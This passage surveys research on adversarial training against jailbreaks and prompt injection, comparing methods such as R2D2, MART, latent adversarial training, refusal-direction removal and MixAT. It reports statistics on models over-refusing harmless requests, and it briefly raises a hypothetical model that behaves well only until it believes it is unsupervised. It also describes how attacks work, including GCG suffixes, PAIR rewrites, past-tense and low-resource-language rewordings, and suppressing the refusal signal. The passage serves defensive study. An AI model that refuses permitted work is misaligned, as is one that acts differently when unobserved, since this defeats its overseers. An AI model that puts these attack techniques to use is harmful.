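On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 and Mistral's instruction-tuned model scored 6.5. The two models had different fine-tuning data, so the half-point difference is only a rough estimate of how much R2D2 training lowered the score. MT-Bench also isn't designed to detect over-refusal.

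A later comparison was less favourable to R2D2. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three models to classify film reviews, using a version of R2D2 and two methods that alter embeddings or activations. R2D2 needed 4 to 22 times as much computing per training step as the other two methods. On the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, GCG attacks still succeeded 58% of the time against the R2D2 classifier, compared with 8% and 2% for the others. He, Lin and colleagues note that more rounds might improve R2D2 but would require more computing.

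### MART: a language model as the attacker

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, used readable prompts instead. They collected about 2,400 hostile prompts by hand and set aside about 1,700 for training. The attacker and defender models both started from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In each of four rounds, the attacker wrote new prompts similar to ones that had worked before. The defender answered them, and two reward models, which imitate human ratings, scored each answer for safety and helpfulness.

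The team added prompts that drew unsafe answers to the attacker's next training set, and answers that scored well on both measures to the defender's. The defender therefore learned mostly from prompts it had just answered well, so this is adversarial training only in a loose sense. In the first round, however, the team also generated answers with a safety instruction placed before the prompt, and in the last round it sampled several answers per prompt. Both steps could supply a good answer to a prompt that the defender had answered badly on its first attempt.

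On 752 held-out prompts from the same hand-collected set, the share of answers rated unsafe by the safety reward model fell from 31.4% before training to 4.8% after four rounds, a reduction of 85%. The share rated unsafe by human raters fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a reduction of about half. The human ratings are better evidence because the reward model was also used to choose the training answers, so the defender could improve its score by giving answers that the reward model wrongly rated as safe. On a separate set of hostile prompts from Anthropic, the share rated unsafe by human raters fell from 12.1% to 4.9%.

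Helpfulness scores fell by only 3% to 4% between the first and fourth rounds on the team's own harmless questions and hardly changed on AlpacaEval, a public set of instructions.

The attacker's success rate rose from 29.7% in the first round to 31.9% in the second, then fell to 10.2% in the fourth. Ge and colleagues stopped there because the attacker's prompts no longer yielded enough useful training data. The rate could have fallen because the attacker stopped finding new kinds of attack, so the human ratings on other prompts are needed to show that the defender improved.

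### What happens when both sides spend more

R2D2 and MART each trained a model of one size against an attacker with one budget. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) varied both model size and attack budget in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. The 2025 conference version of their paper covers Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, although they adversarially trained Qwen models only up to 7 billion. Most of the tasks were classification, such as detecting spam. A wrong label is easy to verify, and even the smallest models could do most of these tasks well when they were not under attack.

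In each round of adversarial training, the researchers ran GCG on 200 examples, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds took it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computing overall, because each round used more of it.

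Howe's group then asked how much computing an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the results for each model size lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to

$$A = c_N\, D^{\,s}$$

where $D$ is the computing spent on adversarial training, $A$ is the computing the attacker needs, $s$ is the slope of the line, and $c_N$ depends on the model's size $N$. If $s$ were 1, doubling the defender's effort would force the attacker to double theirs. For every size tested, $s$ was below 1. With $s = 0.5$, a value chosen only for illustration, a defender who spent 100 times as much would make the attacker spend only 10 times as much.

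Larger models shifted the lines in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues infer that attacking could eventually take more computing than defending if models keep growing and the trend continues. They are extrapolating from spam classifiers with at most 12 billion weights and from one compute-intensive way of finding training examples. The slopes were also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. The most practical result for an experimenter is that attack success rose smoothly with the amount of computing the attacker used, even against adversarially trained models.

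Studies disagree about whether size alone makes a model harder to attack. Ganguli and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion weights, but that other models did not. Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between size and resistance to attack within model families between 7 and 70 billion weights. Howe's group found no reliable benefit from size for classifiers without safety training, but a steady one for Qwen's chat models, which had had it. The group suspects that larger models learn more from each safety example. But the Llama 2 chat models in Mazeika's comparison had also had safety training, so that doesn't fully explain the disagreement. An experimenter should therefore compare models of the same size.

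### Experiments from 2026

Researchers have recently paid closer attention to over-refusal. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) took 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, and sampled 64 answers to each from Llama-3-8B. They kept the 2,388 prompts that sometimes but not always drew a harmful answer, according to a majority of three judges, and used one of the model's own harmless answers to each as the training target. They then trained the model on the half of these prompts that had succeeded most often, on a random half, or on ordinary harmless prompts as a control. In some versions they added an equal number of lookalikes, harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

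| Training data | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Refusal of harmless lookalikes | Refusal of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half and lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

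The control shows that fine-tuning by itself accounts for little of the over-refusal. Training on about 1,200 attack prompts was enough to make the model refuse most harmless requests that resembled a jailbreak, and a third of ordinary ones. Adding harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks to the training data reduced some of this over-refusal but made the model modestly less safe.

Choosing the hardest prompts helped less than it appears from the first column. With lookalikes included, it lowered attack success by 2.8 percentage points but raised refusal of lookalikes by 19 points. Part of the drop in attack success may come from the model becoming more cautious in general. Gupta and colleagues also measured difficulty only once, on the original model, and tested on fixed prompts, so their results do not show how well the trained model would resist a new search.

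*CHASE* (2026), which used an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, found a similar pattern of refusals. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, its defender complied with more than 60% of factual questions but refused more than 70% of prompts involving figurative language, the privacy of fictional characters, or games and stories. Jailbreaks often use fiction and role-play, so the defender had learned to associate that framing with attacks.

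Adversarial training has worked better against prompt injection. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trained Qwen3.6-27B on injections found with PAIR, keeping the best of 240 candidates. They tested it on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents, with an adaptive attack allowed 800 attempts per task. The attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence trained on fixed, simple injections. The highest success rate across three adaptive attacks was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. Nine tests of ordinary usefulness showed no noticeable loss.

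Part of this improvement came from a different loss. Meta-SecAlign uses DPO, a common method that trains a model to prefer a good answer $y^{+}$ over a bad one $y^{-}$ by a wider margin than a reference model does. The reference is normally the original model reading the same input, which here contains the injection. Chen and colleagues let the reference model read the input without it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x_{\text{clean}})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x_{\text{clean}})}$$

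In this formula, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss changes the weights less as the margin $m$ grows. If an injection often succeeds against the original model, then under DPO the new model reaches a large margin just by improving on a bad reference, and the weight changes become small too soon. With the clean input as the reference, the margin starts lower, so the loss keeps changing the weights for longer on those examples. Training on PAIR's injections reduced attack success by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack, and the new loss reduced it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

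These results may not carry over to jailbreaks, because prompt injection is an easier problem in two ways. The correct response is known, because it is the one the model would have given without the injection. The model is also told which text is untrusted, so it can ignore instructions there without judging whether they are harmful. With a jailbreak, the harmful request comes from the user, and the model has to distinguish it from a harmless request with similar wording.

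### From one kind of attack to another

Resistance carries over best between similar attacks. Howe's group tested models trained on GCG attacks against BEAST, which also appends a string to the prompt but builds it one token at a time without gradients. Models of all sizes became more resistant to BEAST, roughly in proportion to their resistance to GCG. Training on random strings helped much less against GCG, lowering its success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75% and hardly helping larger ones.

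Moving the attack string undid much of the protection. When the researchers inserted it 90% of the way through the prompt instead of at the end, large models kept most of their resistance and small ones kept less. No model was reliably protected when the string came at the beginning, although they ran that test only once per model. The attack method was still GCG, so the resistance the models had learned depended partly on the string's position.

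Ge's group found a similar limit when it trained its defender on GCG suffixes instead of the attacker model's prompts. The suffixes drew the most unsafe answers in the first round and lost their effect after one round of training, but the defender improved only modestly on hostile prompts written in ordinary language. The researchers thought the defender could easily identify ungrammatical text at the end of a prompt. Redwood Research had suspected its injury classifier of using the same shortcut.

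Some evidence suggests that training on readable attacks protects against other kinds of attack better than training on GCG prompts does. After Chen's group trained a model only on text injections written by PAIR, the model also became more resistant to GCG and to injections hidden in images. But that experiment used a newer model, a different loss and a different threat model from R2D2's, any of which could explain the broader protection. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on GCG prompts and another on PAIR prompts, with the same loss and computing budget, then attack each copy with both methods. Mazeika and colleagues more cautiously suggested, based on their own results, that training may need several dissimilar attacks at once.

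## Experiments that alter embeddings and activations

Training against several dissimilar attacks takes a lot of computation when each attack needs its own search over tokens. An experimenter can instead alter a model's embeddings or its activations, which are the numbers each layer computes while processing a prompt. A single gradient calculation shows how to change all these numbers at once to make a harmful answer more likely, so the attack doesn't have to test candidate prompts as GCG does.

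Xhonneux and colleagues counted 2,565 forward passes (runs of the model) and five backward passes (gradient calculations) for each attack in R2D2. Their own attack on embeddings takes ten of each.

### Relaxed adversarial training

The idea of searching an easier space than that of real inputs predates these experiments. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a powerful model that behaves unacceptably only on inputs its developers cannot construct. For example, it might behave well until it received convincing evidence that it was unsupervised, which the developers might be unable to forge. He proposed letting the adversary search for a pseudo-input, which describes an input without supplying it.

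Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, built on this proposal and set out Christiano's two conditions for it. The adversary must be able to find a pseudo-input easily on which the model behaves unacceptably, if one exists, and it must remain feasible for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input. A description such as "an input that contains X" is acceptable, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because it assumes the failure and no amount of training could remove it.

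The post also gives an approximation for the probability of unacceptable behaviour in use:

$$P(\text{failure}) \approx \max_{d}\; P(d)\, P(\text{failure}\mid d)$$

Here $d$ is a description and $P(d)$ is the probability that a real input fits it. Suppose one description leads to failure half the time but fits one input in a million, while another leads to failure 1% of the time and fits one input in a thousand. The second contributes 20 times as much risk as the first, and a description that no real input fits contributes none.

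The experiments below use altered embeddings or activations instead of descriptions. They also replace $P(d)$ with a limit on the size of the change. This limit is easy to compute but has no direct connection to what people type.

### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues search over embeddings. Let $E(x)$ be the embeddings of a harmful request and $y^{-}$ a harmful answer to it. The attack repeats the following step ten times:

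$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log \pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid E(x)+\delta)\big)$$

Each step shifts every number in the embeddings by the same amount $\eta$, in whichever direction makes the harmful answer more probable. The total change to each token's embedding cannot exceed $\epsilon$, which for Mistral-7B was a twentieth of the average embedding's size.

The weight update then trains the model towards a fixed refusal and away from the harmful answer. The data contain seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request. Early versions of the model stopped answering harmless requests because the training put too much weight on avoiding the harmful answer, so the team added a cutoff beyond which making that answer less likely barely lowers the loss. They also tried R2D2's bounded loss, $-\log(1-p)$, but could not get a model that was both robust and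 useful.

A second version, called CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It uses a preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid E(x)+\delta)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid E(x))} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid E(x)+\delta)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid E(x))}$$

The original model $\pi_0$ receives the unaltered request, as it receives the clean input in SecPO's loss for prompt injection. The loss is lowest when $h$ equals $1/(2\beta)$, which is 2 for $\beta = 0.25$. The odds of the refusal over the harmful answer are then about 7.4 ($e^2$) times the original model's odds on the unaltered request. Raising the odds further increases the loss, which keeps the model from drifting towards refusing everything.

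The team trained five small chat models with 2 to 7 billion weights and tested them on 40 HarmBench requests. They also wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style, such as asking for a story. The table gives results for three of the models:

| Model and training | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
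| Phi-3-Mini, with conversations | 5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |
| Gemma-2B, original | 70% | 27.5% | 100% | 5.76 |
| Gemma-2B, with conversations | 5% | 15% | 100% | 4.64 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 4.58 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
| Mistral-7B, with conversations | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |

Training on altered embeddings made all the models more resistant to GCG, although the training included no GCG prompts. The effect on PAIR was inconsistent. Phi-3-Mini with CAPO scored zero on some attacks, but it gave harmful answers to 17.5% of requests when the team put 64 examples of compliance in front of each one.

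In the same tests, the model trained with R2D2 answered only 42.5% of the harmless commands. It refused to tell a story when the request began with "Tell me", but complied when it began with "Could you please". Polite wording also got harmful answers to 12.5% of HarmBench requests, although GCG had succeeded on none. HarmBench's training requests are mostly commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse requests because they were phrased as commands.

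Xhonneux and colleagues checked whether the attacks were responsible for the improvement. When they trained with CAPO's loss but no attack, GCG's success rate hardly changed, falling by 2.5 percentage points on Gemma and rising by 2.5 on Phi-3-Mini. A single large attack step worked about as well as ten small ones, cutting GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points compared with 52.5. The difference is four requests, but the result suggests that an experimenter can start with the one-step version and avoid most of the attack's computation.

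According to the paper, R2D2 uses 299 times as much compute in total as CAPO, and the paper's figures imply about 700 times as much as the version with conversations. These totals assume that R2D2 makes 2,000 updates with 32 attack prompts each, but Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 updates with eight prompts each, so compute per attack is a safer comparison.

### Latent adversarial training

Attacks can also act deeper in the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, expected this to help because inner layers represent concepts more abstractly. One change there might have the same effect as many different prompts. If $f_\theta$ is the part of the model up to the chosen layer and $g_\theta$ is the rest, the objective is

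$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

This attack is untargeted. It makes the correct output $y$ less likely without aiming for any particular wrong one.

In one test, they trained a classifier on Redwood Research's injury data while altering the activations in the third of its 24 layers, then tested it on attacks that Redwood's contractors had written. They compared methods by the best trade-offs each offered between performance on ordinary texts and on adversarial ones. By that measure, training with latent attacks improved results only 1.1% more than training with attacks on embeddings.

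The researchers also trained Llama-2-7B-chat and measured how improbable harmful text became under the model, but they did not test any jailbreaks. Training with latent attacks did better than training with embedding attacks on one dataset and about the same on another. The researchers found latent training less predictable than embedding training, because results depended on the choice of layer and they had no principled way to set the size of the change.

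Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted and tested it on jailbreaks. Their attacker and defender minimise mirror-image losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log p^{-} - \log(1-p^{+}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log p^{+} - \log(1-p^{-})$$

Here $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are the probabilities of a refusal and a harmful answer under the attack. The attack alters activations only at the prompt's tokens, in four layers spread through the network, with a separate size limit for each layer. The defence uses the bounded loss that Xhonneux and colleagues had abandoned, and its models remained useful, so an experimenter should try both forms of the loss.

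For Llama-3-8B, the team compared ordinary refusal training with a version that added attacks on both embeddings and activations. The figures are attack success rates, and those for the trained models are averages over three runs:

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
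| Opening words of the reply supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Refusal training produced most of the improvement, except against PAIR, where it made the model more vulnerable. Adding the internal attacks then lowered every remaining attack success rate. The Llama-3 experiment had no version trained with embedding attacks alone, so it doesn't show how much the embedding and latent attacks each contributed. The team did train such a version of Llama-2-7B, and adding latent attacks there gave the best average resistance. Llama-3's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, while its compliance with harmless requests barely changed.

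The absolute attack success rates depend heavily on the judge. PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3 was 54.0% under HarmBench's judge, compared with 8.9% under the judge used in the table. The methods ranked similarly under both.

When the attack used in training only made refusal less likely, rather than aiming at a harmful answer, the trained model was much less resistant to GCG and to attacks that supply the opening words of its answer. It was comparable or slightly worse against most other attacks, but kept more of its general ability.

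On Llama-2-7B, the combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure with over 700 times fewer passes. The saving in processor hours was only about 36-fold, probably because a processor can run many of GCG's candidate prompts at once. Counting passes therefore overstates how much time or money an experimenter will save.

Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak their Llama-3 model by hand, for instance by presenting a request as a question about history. They also used the method to remove planted backdoors.

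### Removing the refusal signal

Both kinds of training still need an inner loop to find each change. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, replaced it with a formula. Arditi and colleagues had found earlier that year that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in their activations. An experimenter can estimate that direction by subtraction:

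$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} a(x)$$

Here $H$ is a set of harmful requests, $B$ is a set of harmless ones, and $a(x)$ is a layer's activations at the last token of the user's message. During training, the method removes this component from some harmful requests at every layer and trains the model to refuse them anyway, so the model has to recognise harm by other signs. Because the weights keep changing, the method recalculates $r$ every four updates from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

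Yu and colleagues found evidence that real jailbreaks suppress the same signal. Successful prompts from GCG, PAIR and two other attacks shifted the activations in roughly the opposite direction to $r$. When the researchers reset the signal to its usual value for harmful requests, nearly all of these attacks stopped working. A change based on $r$, taken from one of the last few layers, also lowered the model's preference for refusing more than almost any of 99 random changes did.

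The shift in activations is the strongest evidence here. The reset is less informative because a strong refusal signal makes a model refuse almost anything, so the reset could block an attack that worked in some other way. Random changes are also a weak baseline because few of them will come near the worst case in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The training results don't depend on that explanation. Yu and colleagues compared several methods on 400 harmful requests:

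| Training | Forward/backward passes | Llama-3-8B: GCG | Llama-3-8B: PAIR | Mistral-7B: GCG | Mistral-7B: PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.1% | 29.9% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| Refusals only | 1/1 | 28.3% | 29.1% | 57.5% | 43.4% |
| R2D2 | 2,566/6 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 22.7% | 39.5% |
| Altered embeddings | 11/11 | 11.8% | 16.1% | 19.9% | 45.7% |
| Altered activations | 11/11 | 9.1% | 20.7% | – | – |
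| Refusal signal removed | 1.5/1 | 13.3% | 11.5% | 16.6% | 21.8% |

Removing the signal gave the best resistance to PAIR on both models and took little more computation than ordinary refusal training. Yu and colleagues report that it took 1,700 times less computation than R2D2, which matches the ratio of forward passes alone. Counting backward passes as well gives a ratio of about 1,000. The comparison with altered activations is less direct, because Yu and colleagues tested a model that Sheshadri's group had already trained on other data.

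Over-refusal hardly changed. The Llama-3 model complied with 97.6% of harmless XSTest prompts after training, up from 97.2% before. But the training data included 150 other XSTest prompts, so a more convincing test would use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and are unrelated to the training data.

Many of the GCG prompts that still worked made the model answer in another language or in slang. The harmless requests that define $r$ were ordinary English instructions. Yu and colleagues suggest calculating $r$ from a more varied set of requests.

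### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, which Zou and others introduced in 2024, also act on activations but involve no adversarial search. The experimenter gives the model harmful requests with harmful answers and trains its activations to point away from those of the original model on the same text, while keeping them close to the original on ordinary text. Yu and colleagues describe the method as short-circuiting how a model gathers information about an unsafe request. The goal is to disrupt the internal states that produce a harmful answer, whichever prompt led to them, so the training does not need to anticipate the prompt.

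This works only if a new attack takes the model through states similar to those in the training data, and training without a search doesn't test that assumption. Results from a related technique, RMU, give some evidence that a search helps. RMU is a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. It trains the model's activations on such material towards a random vector and leaves other activations alone. When Sheshadri and colleagues added latent attacks to RMU, the model's score on a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge fell from 28.4% to 24.4%, where guessing gives 25%.

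The team then retrained each model repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. Scores on the biology test reached 50.3% after plain RMU and 43.0% after RMU with latent attacks, compared with 62.5% for the original model. Adding latent attacks made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it remained. Outside attackers have since got past circuit breakers and several other defences described here.

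### Cheaper attacks and more varied ones

In July 2026, He and colleagues described an attempt to further reduce the computation that latent training needs. They reported that the inner search still took about two-thirds of the computation, so they ran it on a cut-down copy of the model and applied the resulting changes to the full one. They also froze the model's weights and trained only a small correction to its activations, with at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model.

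The results depended on which units the copy kept and how many. For Pythia-1.4B, removing a quarter of the units in one type of layer raised GCG's success rate against the trained model from 26% to 33% when the team kept the units with the most influence on the loss, and to 95% when it chose units at random. Removing half raised the rate to 89% even when the team kept the most influential units. The position of the correction also mattered. GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction was applied only to the last token, compared with 26% when it covered the last 20 tokens.

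Together, the two measures reduced computation per update by an average of 29.6% across three models, but by only 16% on the largest, Llama-3.1-8B. On that model, GCG succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 2% after full latent training. All three models were classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show whether computation would fall as much for models that generate answers. A 16% reduction doesn't justify that loss of resistance if the experimenter has enough compute for full latent training.

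In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues raised the separate problem that adversarial training may teach a model to resist only one form of failure. An attack that aims for a fixed harmful answer produces much the same failure every time, usually direct compliance, and removing a single refusal signal has a similar effect. Real jailbreaks also draw out role-play, computer code and answers in other languages.

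Their attack has no target answer. It learns a set of directions $v_1,\dots,v_K$ and adds each in turn to the activations of an early layer. It then measures the average shift $c_k$ that each direction causes in a later layer across a batch of harmful requests. The search maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix $C = [c_1,\dots,c_K]$. This norm grows when the shifts are large, consistent across requests and different from one another. For example, two shifts of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 2 if they are perpendicular, but only 1.41 if they are identical. The defender learns to refuse harmful requests under every direction and to keep its original answers to harmless ones.

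The learned directions did produce different kinds of answer, including code, role-play and other languages. The researchers tested three models with seven attacks and scored each answer for harmfulness on a scale where lower is better. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | GCG | TAP | Request hidden in code | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 34.3 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
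| Targeted latent attacks | 6.9 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| Refusal signal removed | 6.2 | 15.1 | 18.9 | 16.7% |
| Target-free attacks | 1.3 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 12.5% |

The earlier methods hardly improved on the original model when requests were hidden in code, which supports the argument about uniform failures. The pattern was the same on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. TAP, which like PAIR uses another model to rewrite prompts, remained the most effective attack on Qwen after target-free training. Over-refusal also more than doubled, though it rose less than with the other methods. On Llama-3-8B, the refusal rate for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose from 10.0% to 19.5%.

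Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of directions, and tested this by training copies of Qwen on different sets of them. A copy trained on the 64 most dissimilar directions resisted attacks as well as one trained on all 512, and both did better than a copy trained on a single targeted direction. This comparison does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of the number of directions, which would require a copy trained on 64 similar directions.

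### Internal changes that no prompt can produce

Prompts can produce only some of the activations that a search over activations can reach. Casper and colleagues consider the wider search an advantage because it may find failures that developers would miss by testing only real inputs. But by Hubinger's formula, activations that no prompt produces carry no risk, and training against them uses computation and may make the model refuse more often.

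Training on altered embeddings must help mostly through generalisation. It improved resistance to GCG, even though the altered embeddings rarely match real tokens and GCG adds new tokens, which the training attack does not. Raising the limit on the size of the alterations would include more real attacks, but the limit cannot rise indefinitely. With no limit, Xhonneux and colleagues could force harmful answers from every model they tested, including the trained ones. Training against such attacks would violate Christiano's condition that the model must be able to succeed.

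The evidence conflicts on whether resistance to internal changes predicts resistance to prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the two among versions of Gemma, with a p-value of 0.0075. Those figures imply that they compared only four models. Yu and colleagues compared different methods and got the opposite result. When they removed the refusal signal from Llama-3 models during testing, the model trained on altered activations gave harmful answers 45.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the model trained without the signal. Yet GCG succeeded less often against the first model (9.1%) than the second (13.3%). Internal attacks may allow quick comparisons of settings within one method, but comparing different methods requires testing with typed prompts.

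An experimenter could also test whether the changes used in training need to be ones that prompts can produce. Yu and colleagues measured the activation shifts that real jailbreaks cause, and these shifts define a set of directions. The experimenter could train one copy of a model on changes within that set and another on equally large changes outside it, then test both on new jailbreaks. If the second copy did as well as the first, there would be little reason to restrict the search to states that prompts can produce.

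## Experiments that widen the range of training examples

The methods above start from a fixed list of harmful requests and mostly search near each one for a change that makes the model comply. Such a search can miss simple changes. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests in the past tense, up to 20 times each. The R2D2 model, which was trained on GCG prompts, gave harmful answers to 23% of the original requests and 98% of the reworded ones. GPT-4o's rate rose from 1% to 57% after one rewording and 88% after up to 20. Under a stricter judge, R2D2's rate rose from 21% to 56%.

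Future-tense versions succeeded less often than past-tense ones on the other seven models, but almost as often on R2D2 (94%). So something other than the past tense may have made R2D2 fail. The past-tense rewording also turned commands into questions, and Xhonneux and colleagues had found that R2D2 learned to refuse requests partly because they were phrased as commands.

A developer can easily close such a gap once it is known, though it is harder to prepare a model for rewordings that nobody has thought of. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on 50 other requests. When these refusals made up 5% of the training data, attack success fell from 74% to zero, but refusal of harmless requests on similar topics rose from 3% to 22%. When they made up 2%, attack success was 24% and refusal of harmless requests was 6%.

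Translation used to be a similar gap. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) got harmful answers to fewer than 1% of requests in English, but to about 79% when an attacker could try several languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Newer models do much better. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025 on 47 translated requests, and only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any of four African languages. Conversations of several turns still often drew harmful answers, but they did in English too.

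Ordinary safety training may explain part of this improvement. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that safety training in 43 languages also lowered attack success in 16 languages left out of training. But tests with plain translated requests can mislead. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) found that models were safer in widely used languages than in others when requests were plain, but more vulnerable in the widely used languages when prompts were adversarial.

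### Prompts that work on many models

Hu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harmful prompt. A data-specific prompt is one that would plausibly come before harmful text in ordinary language. Such a prompt tends to work on many models because they learn from much the same text. A model-specific prompt exploits a peculiarity of one model and usually fails on others.

A 2024 experiment compared rewording requests in the past tense with adding GCG suffixes built on another model, Vicuna. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, each attack succeeded on 47% of requests under the same judge. Against the newer GPT-4o, the suffixes succeeded on 1% and the rewording on 65%.

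Readable wording isn't enough to make a prompt transfer between models. In *MixAT*, PAIR prompts written to attack Zephyr-7B worked on only 20% of requests against Llama-3-8B, which gave harmful answers to 25% of the plain requests. A new PAIR search against Llama-3-8B reached 67.5%, though some of that advantage comes from extra attempts, since the search could adapt to Llama's answers. Finding out whether a prompt is data-specific therefore requires testing it on several models.

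This distinction suggests that adversarial training can fall short in two ways. The inner loop may fail to find the worst change to a given prompt, or the training set may lack the right prompts to start from. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier work concentrated on the first problem and neglected the second.

### Starting from a paraphrase

The method in *MixAT* changes where the embedding attack starts. It uses PAP, an attack that rewrites a request with one of 40 persuasion strategies. In half of the training batches, the embedding attack starts from a plain request, and in the other half from a paraphrase. The set of possible attacks in the second half is

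$$\mathcal{N}(x)=\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\,\}$$

where $R(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of request $x$, and $\delta$ is a change of limited size to the embeddings of the paraphrase $x'$. The attack can therefore reach regions far from the original wording without a token search.

Dékány and colleagues compared this with embedding attacks alone, paraphrases alone, and a version that alternates between the two without combining them. They also tried replacing a tenth of the training examples with GCG prompts. The table shows attack success on 40 HarmBench requests, and compliance with the harmless requests in XSTest:

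| Training | Zephyr-7B: any attack | Llama-3-8B: GCG | Llama-3-8B: PAIR | Llama-3-8B: any attack | Llama-3-8B: XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90% | 98.0% |
| Altered embeddings | 67.5% | 7.5% | 70% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Paraphrases | 77.5% | 52.5% | 22.5% | 70% | 84.4% |
| Alternating | 22.5% | 20% | 25% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| MixAT | 15% | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25% | 40.0% |
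| MixAT with GCG | 7.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 15% | 47.6% |

Training on only one kind of attack left a model open to the other. The embedding-trained Llama resisted GCG but not PAIR, and the paraphrase-trained Llama did no better against GCG than the original model. MixAT protected against PAIR even though the only paraphrases in its training came from PAP, so resistance to one rewriting method carried over to another. Most of MixAT's remaining failures on Llama came from GCG.

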